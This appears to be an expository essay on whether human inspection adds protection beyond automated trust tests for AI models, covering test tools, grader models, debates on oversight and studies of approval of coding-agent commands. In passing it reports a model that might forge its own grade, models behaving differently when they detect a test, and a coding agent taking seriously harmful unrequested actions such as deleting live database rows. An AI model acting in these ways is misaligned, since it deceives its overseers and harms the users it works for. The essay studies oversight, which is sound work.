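# Human inspection of AI models as a check on automated trust tests

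## What automated trust tests report and what a person can inspect

An automated trust test is a program that runs an AI model on many inputs and reports whether the model meets set requirements, such as equal treatment of two groups, robustness to small changes in the input, or safety. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and auditors run them on models that other people built. In human inspection, which is slower, a person examines the model's outputs, its internal numbers or the test results before deciding whether to rely on the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a legal demand of this kind, since it requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

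A program can try thousands of inputs in the time a person needs to read a few. If a model has passed an automated test, the value of having a person inspect it too depends on what the test measured and whether the person can find the faults it missed.

### How a test works: IBM's AITEST

*Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes AITEST, a tool from IBM researchers that is old for this field but simple enough to show every step. It tests models that classify table rows (loan applications, for example) or text, and models that forecast time series. The tester first registers the model by giving AITEST the address where the model accepts queries and uploading its training data, then chooses the properties to check and a threshold for each. AITEST generates test cases, sends them to the model, and displays how many passed and how many failed.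 The tester can also open the measured values and the failing samples, with a short explanation of each.

The form of a test case depends on the property being tested. For correctness, a case is one input with a known right answer. For individual discrimination, it is a pair of inputs that differ only in an attribute such as race or gender, and the case fails if the model labels the two differently. Group discrimination needs a set of inputs. AITEST compares the rates at which two groups receive the favourable decision, and by default the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. In an invented example, a bank's model that approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. It would pass if it approved 48 of the women, which would raise the ratio to 0.8. A requirement like this, with a limit a computer can check, is called a constraint. The constraint result is what the test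 reports: pass or fail, the measured value, and sometimes the failing cases.

Testing with these pairs doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance. Software engineers call the method metamorphic testing. *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that ranks job applicants. No one can state the correct rank of a given résumé, but adding relevant keywords should move it up, so if it moves down, something is wrong.

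A pass holds only for the inputs that the test tried. AITEST generates inputs that resemble the training data, and it uses a simple decision tree that imitates the model to spread them over the model's decision paths. When Aggarwal and colleagues set the tool to assume a different population, the results shifted by 15% to 194%, depending on the property, compared with ordinary test data. A follow-up paper, *Automated Testing of AI Models* (Haldar, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2021), reports tests of a model that reads handwritten digits. The model was right 99.8% of the time on ordinary images and 91% after zooming and blurring, but only 10% on images that a search procedure had altered to fool it. A tester who ran only the ordinary images would have had no warning of the two lower figures.

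IBM's evidence that AITEST finds real faults is thin. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the tool found issues in all six client text models they tried, and that retraining on the failing cases improved those models, but the paper omits the details because of client confidentiality. Finding issues in all six models also doesn't show how many faults the tool missed.

Failing samples sometimes show more about an error than the score does. Haldar and colleagues tested speech recognition by adding background noise to recordings and measuring the share of words transcribed wrongly. With wind noise, "I need a minute" became "I need a man", an error rate of 0.25. Anyone who reads the transcript can see that the wrong word changed the meaning of the request, which is more serious than the error rate suggests. AITEST also lets the tester play the recording with and without the noise.

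### When another model grades the answers

Chatbots write free text, and there is usually no single right label to compare it with, so a second language model often grades the answers. *Model Grading*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, includes a test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are mistaken. Inspect sends the grading model the user's question, the chatbot's answer, and an instruction to mark the answer correct if it pushes back on the false belief. The grading model writes out its reasoning and ends with a C for correct or an I for incorrect. Inspect extracts that letter from each response, and the score is the share of Cs.

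Several default settings affect what such a score means. The grading model receives only the original question and the final answer, unless the tester asks to include the conversation in between. If the tester names no grader, the model under test grades itself. Grades for borderline answers can change from one run to the next, and the score excludes any answer that gets no readable grade. A model could also write a fake grade into its answer, so Inspect surrounds each answer with markers containing a random code, which it creates only after the model has answered.

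*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK institute, reports that grading models have shown mixed reliability and may have systematic biases, for instance by type of response or by subject. Grading models will therefore pass some bad answers.

The final report may leave out even more detail. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, combines the verdicts of several evaluator models in its AILuminate safety benchmark and turns them into a grade relative to a reference system. "Poor" means the tested system gave more than three times as many violating responses as the reference. A reader who has only the grade cannot tell which responses violated the standard, or how badly. Version 1.0 covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. It leaves out hazards such as bias that need a longer conversation to appear, so a company whose customers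 have long chats with a model learns little about those hazards from it.

### What a person can look at, and who gets to look

A person can inspect a model's outputs, such as a loan decision, a diagnosis or a chatbot's reply. They can also inspect constraint results, either by reading only the verdict or by going through the cases behind it. With more access, they can examine the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They can also examine the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes while processing a particular input. Activations change with each input, while the parameters stay the same.

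Black-box access lets an inspector only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the parameters and activations, though definitions vary slightly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access in AI auditing, also includes the training procedure and source code in white-box access, but typically not the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts code, data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. This division is more useful here because an inspector can have all of a model's weights without knowing what data produced them.

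Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while still reaching decisions in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence of how the actual system behaves. The two positions are compatible, since outputs are good evidence of how a system behaves on the inputs someone tested. The dispute is over how much anyone can conclude from them about its behaviour on other inputs.

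How much a person can inspect depends heavily on their role. The developer can see everything. An outside auditor sees what the developer grants access to, and Casper and colleagues found that, as of early 2024, publicly known voluntary audits of leading private models had relied mainly on black-box access. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system in its work, such as a hospital or a bank. Operators see real cases in their setting and may also have a dashboard. *The SPATIAL Architecture*, by Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues, describes a prototype in which small programs called AI sensors measure properties such as fairness and accuracy while an application runs, and staff watch the figures and adjust the model. The end user, who uses the output or is affected by the decision, usually sees one result.

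| Inspector | Outputs | Parameters and activations | Constraint results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Any it chooses to generate | Yes | Yes, with the failing cases |
| Outside auditor | Any it can obtain by queries | Only if the developer grants access | From its own tests, plus what the developer shares |
| Operator | Those from its own work, with their context | Rarely, unless the developer has published the weights | Often a summary or a dashboard |
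| End user | Usually the decision in their own case | Normally no | Seldom |

People with less access to a model can still know relevant facts that its developer does not. A refused loan applicant cannot detect group discrimination, because a single refusal is not enough to compute an approval ratio. But the applicant knows whether the income on the form is right, and the developer does not. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a radiologist, who can correct the report on one patient, and a system designer, who looks across many patients for signs that the model's performance is drifting.

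### When looking adds something

A human check is a formality unless the person has information that the test did not use. A reviewer who compares the ratio of 0.8 with the limit of 0.8 and signs the form has only repeated a calculation. A loan officer can add something if they know that the bank has just started lending to farmers and that the training data contain none. The person must also be able to recognise a fault and have the time and authority to act on it.

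Gaube and colleagues break these conditions down further. The relevant signs must be available, and the overseer must notice them, interpret them correctly, and be both permitted and able to intervene. The check fails if any of these conditions is not met. When they applied their scheme to a hiring system, they found two people formally in charge of oversight and a risk that neither would take responsibility. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

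Simple arithmetic shows how much a check is worth. The detection rate of a test or a reviewer is the share of real faults that it, or they, catch. The conditional detection rate, *q*, is the share that the person catches among the faults the automated test has missed. If the test misses a share *m* of all faults, then the share that gets past both is

*m*(1 − *q*).

In a hypothetical case, an automated test misses 10% of faults. If a human reviewer catches half of the missed faults, 5% of all faults get through. If the reviewer catches only 5% of the missed faults, 9.5% of all faults get through, and the organisation has paid for a human check that lowered the miss rate by half a percentage point.

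The ordinary detection rate can hide this. In this example, a reviewer who copies the test's verdict has a detection rate of 90% but a *q* of zero.

The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled doctors who read breast X-rays with a program that marks suspicious spots. They separated the doctor's failures on cancers the program missed from those on cancers it marked. In their worked example, which uses values chosen to be realistic in scale, a fifth of the cases are difficult, and both doctor and program do worse on those. Their figures imply that the doctor finds about 76% of all cancers but only 39% of the ones the program missed. The share of cancers that both miss is 8.4%, whereas multiplying their average miss rates, which assumes that they fail independently, would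 give 3.2%.

Their model has another term, which *m*(1 − *q*) leaves out. In the same example, the program marked another 15% of cancers, but the doctor dismissed them. The equivalent for a trust test is a manager who approves a model that failed, so *m*(1 − *q*) is complete only where nobody can do that.

Shared difficulty can lower *q* even for a perfectly conscientious reviewer. Relying on the test can also lower it. The faults that count towards *q* are those on which the test raised no alarm, so a reviewer who takes a pass as a sign that there is little to find will relax on exactly these cases. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes this pattern in other settings, where an operator fails to react to a dangerous situation because the computer gave no warning. Experience may make it worse, since someone who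 has seen the test be right many times has some reason to trust it. Strigini and colleagues expected that readers could become more complacent about the program's prompts over time, though they also thought some might get better at spotting its failures.

It may help if people make their own judgement before seeing the program's. Strigini and colleagues preferred that the doctor read the X-ray alone before looking at the program's marks, which protects the doctor's judgement but takes more labour. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical studies that used this order. The clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was better than the clinicians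 to begin with, and Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

The studies' own counts suggest a different problem, at least in these studies, which is that people too often rejected the AI's correct answers. In one study on knee scans, radiologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 21 times, but kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right 238 times. The other three unsuccessful studies show the same tendency. Committing to an answer first may keep people from deferring too much but make them stubborn, though the seven studies were not designed as a controlled test of that. The knee radiologists corrected about two thirds of the AI's errors, a respectable *q*, but they also rejected so many of its correct answers that their final accuracy was 77%, against 80% for the AI alone.

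## Four views on whether people should check the tests

The radiologists who read the knee scans caught most of the AI's errors but were still less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital could respond by giving its doctors better conditions for checking the AI, or by buying a model that doctors can understand. It could also rely on the model's tested accuracy, or stop counting a doctor's signature as protection. Researchers have defended each response, for courts and government agencies as well as hospitals.

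### People as a safeguard for what tests leave out

The case for human inspection is that people write every constraint, and they can include only the requirements they thought of and knew how to measure. Once a model is in use, it receives inputs that its testers did not foresee, and some of the resulting errors are obvious to a person who knows the work. So an organisation that uses AI where mistakes do serious harm needs people who watch the system and can step in, however many tests the model has passed.

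Gaube and colleagues give a detailed recent version of this view. They define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result is not providing oversight in this sense, because nobody gave her the job, the training or the authority. The overseer's work includes judgments about justice and fairness, which a test cannot make by itself. AITEST can compute whether a bank's approval ratio is at least 0.8, but a person has to decide whether 0.8 is fair enough.

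A person who reviews cases one at a time cannot see a pattern across thousands of them, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, developers look at results collected over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to demand retraining. A loan officer who cannot detect unequal approval rates can still pass a suspicious case to someone who has the overall figures.

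*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier proposal by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and want to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues also require the first two.

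People who design a check can easily forget about the checkers' motivation. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked the marks that an AI system had given to student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A university that set up its check this way would nominally have a human in charge, but that person would be bored and rushed.

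Critics object that people often miss errors. Gaube and colleagues agree, and add that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, that relying on AI can weaken the skill needed to oversee it, and that employers may reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. They reply that organisations can change many of these conditions, and that having an overseer does not in itself prove that oversight works. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding standard is that the person takes over when the system fails. A harder standard is that the person catches the system's errors, and the hardest is that the person and AI together do better than either alone. The knee radiologists did fairly well at catching errors but fell short of the hardest standard.

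This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the view hard to refute. Whenever a reviewer misses a fault, a defender can say that one of the conditions was missing. The claim is testable only if someone states in advance which conditions a workplace meets and then measures what its reviewers catch. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that criteria for compliance with oversight rules are hard to turn into measurements. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, which may need built-in limits before deployment.

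### Models built to be read

A person can have information that the model lacks and still be unable to use it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts used in bail and parole decisions to predict new arrests after release. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves. Because they can't see how the score works, they have no good way to decide how far to raise or lower it. Rudin thinks many judges may not know about the omission.

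Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read. She mainly criticizes the common alternative, in which developers keep an opaque model, or black box, and explain it with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. If a surrogate matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so a surrogate for a model too complicated to read must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and its reader cannot tell which.

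A surrogate can also give the right output for the wrong reason. ProPublica, an American news organisation, built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that used race, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not use race beyond those correlations. If she is right, ProPublica's surrogate was a fairly accurate imitation but not a faithful explanation, which would have to name what actually drove the score. (AITEST also uses a surrogate, but only to spread its test cases, so a poor match there costs coverage and doesn't give anyone a false reason.)

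Other explanations give too little information to help. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A person who saw only the husky map might be reassured for no good reason.

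The natural worry about Rudin's proposal is that readable models will make more mistakes, and that defendants and patients will pay for them. She replies that for data in tables with meaningful columns, the loss of accuracy is often negligible. Her best-known example is a model that predicts arrest within two years for three groups of people:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
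- anyone with more than three prior offences

The short model predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions, both for arrest and for no arrest. The short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

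Although the three rules look like something a parole officer might have made up, a program called CORELS found them. Among the possible lists of rules, it looks for the one that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules).

The value of *λ* sets the penalty for complexity. At *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it cuts the error on the training data by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, but CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

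Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models elsewhere. When data is limited, there are usually many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. The argument is plausible but not proven, and Rudin presents it as a theory that would explain why simple models do well in so many fields.

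Reading a model can raise accuracy, because people who understand the results can correct the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounting records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly and exposed false assumptions about how the data was produced. An automated comparison on the fixed dataset could not have exposed those assumptions, since every model relied on the same data.

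She accepts that readable models take more expert time and that many organisations lack staff who can build them. For high-stakes decisions, she thinks the harm a flawed model could do outweighs this extra work. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. COMPAS shows why such rules might matter, since its documentation indicates that people could read the model if its owner published it.

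Rudin's case is strongest for models such as credit and recidivism scores. For images, she describes a neural network that classifies birds by comparing their heads, feathers and other parts with examples learned in training. It is about as accurate as the network it was based on. Nothing comparable exists for a general-purpose chatbot, so her rule would not apply to chatbots. Her argument shows that a readable model gives people true information about how it works, but not that they will use this information well enough to catch the model's faults.

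### Judging a model by its tested behaviour

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues, against a common claim, that people can trust a model without understanding it. Shen's examples are doctors, who rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients, who gradually learn to trust a pacemaker. Shen also argues that understanding a model's inner workings is not sufficient for trust, and that the ability to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient.

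The argument treats an AI system as a tool that turns inputs into outputs. Given the same input, it gives the same output, if one counts any random numbers it uses as part of the input. To trust the tool is to expect it to meet a "trust contract", which sets out the data it will face, the tasks that measure its behaviour, and a rule for success or failure. Anyone who can run the model can gather evidence about whether it will meet the contract. Shen calls each piece of evidence a behaviour certificate and defines the model's trustworthiness as

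*P*(the model succeeds on the contract | the behaviour certificates),

the probability a person gives to success in light of that evidence.

Suppose a bank wants a model to assess next year's loan applicants and requires an error rate below 5% and an approval ratio of at least 0.8. The model's certificates might include last year's results, tests on data that simulate a recession, and a mathematical proof that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. An AITEST constraint result would be one more certificate. How much it should raise the bank's confidence depends on how closely the test cases resemble next year's applicants.

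Rudin's three rules help to show why reading alone is not enough. A judge can read them in less than a minute, but finding out how often they would be right in another state requires trying them on cases with known outcomes.

Medical ethicists have made a similar argument from the history of treatment. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to steady mood for decades without being certain why it works. Surgeons also long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, because a plausible theory suggested that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing gives better grounds for trust than an explanation does. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to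 understand may then lead to missed diagnoses.

The ethicists who argue this way want hospitals to use each model only for the decisions for which someone has shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the model on data from varied settings and then compare it with standard care in trials that follow real patients. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy after that.

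In one much-discussed example, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because they could then correct the weight it gave to asthma. Defenders of testing reply that the network was right about patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use its predictions to decide who needs intensive care, since nobody had tested it for that decision. That is a fair reply, but the network's accuracy did not reveal the danger, and people had to know how hospitals treat patients with asthma to see it.

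Shen would address such gaps by writing better contracts and collecting better certificates. Shen grants that moral principles are hard to express in a form a computer can measure, but wants people to keep working on this instead of turning to interpretability. Shen also grants that readable models can help when a contract is vague, and that reading a model can yield useful evidence from less data. But a person who relies on an explanation has to ask whether it deserves trust, and a weak readable model may deserve less trust than a strong opaque one.

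This view still requires people to write the contract and judge whether each certificate is relevant to it. They must also be able to run the model at will, which a hospital that receives only a vendor's test summary cannot do. For some current systems, repeated runs are less informative than for a loan model. Shen accepts that a model is less predictable to people who don't control its inputs, and people using a chatbot that reads live web pages are in that position. If a model also behaves differently when its inputs look like a test, even a large collection of certificates may describe only how it behaves when tested.

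*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. Having a clinician check the system would justify treating the two cases differently only if that check works.

### Human review as false assurance

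Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, doubts that such checks usually work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask. Green concludes that the policies give a false sense of security by making faulty or disputed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and that they help agencies and vendors escape responsibility.

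In an invented example, a benefits agency wants to buy a program that flags fraud, and critics point out that it wrongly flags many honest claimants. The agency answers that a caseworker will review every flag. The caseworker has two minutes per case and approves nearly all of them. When a claimant loses her income, she learns that a human made the final decision, so the agency blames the caseworker and the vendor blames nobody. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item, Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

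A bad check can do more harm than no check, because people rely on it when they make other decisions. If an agency counts on its reviewers to catch half of the faults that a test missed, and they catch only one in twenty, almost twice as many faults get through as it expected. The agency may have bought a program that it would otherwise have rejected.

Green does not rule out fixing oversight by giving reviewers more time, training and authority, as its defenders would suggest, but he sees limits to how much this can achieve. He would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. He would then have the public review and approve the plan. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

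Green and Gaube's group agree about much of the problem, and Gaube and colleagues cite Green when they warn that overseers may create an illusion of control. They disagree about what an organisation should do while it does not know whether its reviewers catch anything. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for designing the oversight and finding its weak points. Green would not let a government agency go ahead until it had evidence that the oversight works. His approach is safer for people subject to the decision, although it has a drawback when the algorithm would have been better than the officials it would have replaced. It also relies on human judgment, since someone has to read the agency's evidence and could approve it as carelessly as a caseworker might approve the algorithm's advice.

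Green's concern is whether the institution should use the algorithm at all, and what evidence it has for its safeguards. This differs from a proposal to hand routine review to automated checkers, which would change only who reads the outputs. The argument for that proposal is that a program does not get bored and can read every output, so people should deal only with the cases it flags. The grading models that score chatbot answers already do part of this work.

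An agency that installed an automated checker without ever measuring what it catches could therefore fail Green's test completely. The checker may also share the blind spots of the model it checks, most obviously when the two are the same model, as in Inspect's default setting. It could then miss the same faults as the original test, however many outputs it read. What Green says about tired caseworkers gives no reason to think that a second program would do better.

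### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values. A defendant may deserve reasons she can read even if they don't make the decision more accurate, and no experiment can settle whether she does. But each view also depends on claims about what people can do, and researchers can test those claims.

The most direct of these is whether people catch bad outputs, especially those that passed automated tests. If reviewers with enough time and authority catch many of them, Gaube and colleagues are right to treat oversight as a real safeguard. If reviewers miss most of them even under those conditions, Green's doubts apply to well-designed checks as well as careless ones.

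It also matters whether reading the results can expose a bad test. Shen's method needs certificates that are correct and relevant to the contract. If people who read a test's failing cases or full record often find that it measured the wrong thing, a pass or fail verdict is not enough, and someone has to read the details too.

Rudin's position requires that people can use a small model's parameters to find faults, or at least to know when to overrule it. If people can ever learn something decisive from a large neural network's parameters or activations that they could not learn by running it, that would count against Shen's claim that being able to run a model is enough to trust it.

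Finally, explanations and AI reviewers might help people catch faults they cannot catch alone. But Rudin's argument is a reason to expect that explanations of black boxes will sometimes mislead readers. An experiment on such an aid therefore has to count the extra faults people catch, as well as the correct outputs they reject and the faulty ones they accept because of the aid.

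## Whether reviewers catch wrong or dangerous outputs

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many faults there were, so nobody can calculate what share a reviewer caught. Researchers therefore plant known bad outputs among normal ones and record whether the reviewer objects. If they also run the automated test on the same bad outputs, they can calculate the conditional detection rate *q*, the share of the test's misses that reviewers catch.

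### A dangerous command among routine requests

Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve actions before it takes them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 people each received one request that they should have refused.

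A research vendor recruited paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

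Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check, a program that decides whether to allow each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people refused. The remaining overlap figures can be calculated by subtraction.

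| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 dangerous commands and people caught 6 of those, so *q* was about 5%. The check alone let through 11.0% of the dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have reduced that to 10.4%. With only six catches, the true value of *q* could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even at 11%, just under 10% of the dangerous commands would have got past both.

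People refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. At the higher rate, they would have caught about 17 of those 116. Some commands were probably hard for both people and the check to recognise. The experiment scored the two separately, so the 5% doesn't reflect any tendency for people to relax after the check passes a command.

The 5% figure may not apply generally. Anthropic published the study to support making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own work at stake. Developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully, though perhaps not under a deadline.

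Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would also score about 14%. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, their 17% score early in a session reflects some recognition of danger, but their 5% score late in a session reflects very little. Fatigue or habit may not explain the whole decline, because testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

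Some evidence from real work also suggests that people sometimes approve serious mistakes in their own projects. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the tool had done something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly asked for, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for flagged sessions under the automated check was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human review.

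Many users have also chosen to review less. According to Anthropic, 62% have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. No prompt appears in those sessions, so the user's skill at spotting a dangerous command makes no difference.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

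An approval rate of 97% does not by itself prove that people are careless. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 98. The figure looks more suspicious because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which describe the work before it begins.

A plan is probably easier to judge than a single command because it is about the user's goal, which the user knows best. Suppose a developer asks for a login page and the plan includes a new database of users. If the developer knows that the company already has one, they can reject the plan in seconds. To judge a command that deletes a folder, the same developer has to work out which folder it is, what it contains and whether anything else depends on it. The command may also be the sixtieth request of the afternoon, whereas one plan covers a whole piece of work.

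But the 39% doesn't measure what share of the faults in plans people catch. People also reject plans because they change their minds or think of something better, and plans may be wrong more often than commands are. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but reports no test with planted bad plans, which it would need to measure that share. It's still reasonable to think that people engage more with plans.

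A good plan also doesn't guarantee good work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they check coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with some independence. Many developers put a lot of effort into plans to avoid repairs later. When the work was finished, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One developer said that an agent's explanations of its own reasons were wrong about 10% of the time, and were worded so confidently that the errors were hard to notice.

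### When a passed test replaces the review

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. All 17 used agents for their work at least once a week. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and mostly reviewed the code afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts in these reviews:

- Developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
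- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary or its stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Reliance on passed tests weakens the case for human inspection the most. Software tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected output. One developer said that reading test results was easier than going through the code. Another thought that with good enough tests, developers could skip reading the code entirely.

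A reviewer who approves every output that passes the test catches none of the errors the test misses, so *q* is zero. For example, an agent might write a function that calculates delivery charges, with tests that cover only domestic orders. If the function charges foreign customers nothing, all the tests still pass and the reviewer approves the change.

The developer who wanted to treat the code as a black box saw part of this problem, and thought people would have to take full responsibility for the tests and make sure the specification described exactly what the company wanted. A person who does this is still inspecting something useful, the tests. If the agent also writes the tests and nobody reads them, a single misunderstanding can affect both the code and its tests.

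Reviewers can also miss errors when the work is unfamiliar. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line and thought that the lines "looked legit". But even when reading carefully, someone new to a language may not recognise code that looks normal and does the wrong thing. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but it is much weaker if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

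Some developers still reviewed code thoroughly. One read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions would depend on knowing exactly how the code worked. Developers were also stricter with changes to large existing systems than with quick prototypes, where mistakes matter less.

The interviews describe what a small group of people, mostly at one company, said they did on fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not count the faults these developers missed. Their findings are more useful for explaining how a reviewer can sincerely believe that a review adds protection when the tests had already settled its result.

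A later study at a large software company gives an example of what such reviews can miss. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590. One developer described a change in which AI had fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way people nearly always viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone into the shared code. Interviewees said that changes like this may pass the tests, and that recognising the damage takes knowledge of the wider product. Human reviewers can add that knowledge if they have it and use it.

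### More changes for each reviewer

Reviewers also need time, and AI tools have increased the amount of code awaiting review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges it.

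By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one with a written human comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

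The median reviewer at the company kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. As the number of pull requests tripled, the total number of substantive reviews rose by about two thirds, but the number of pull requests without one rose about fourfold. A reviewer who approves silently may have read the change closely and found nothing to say, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

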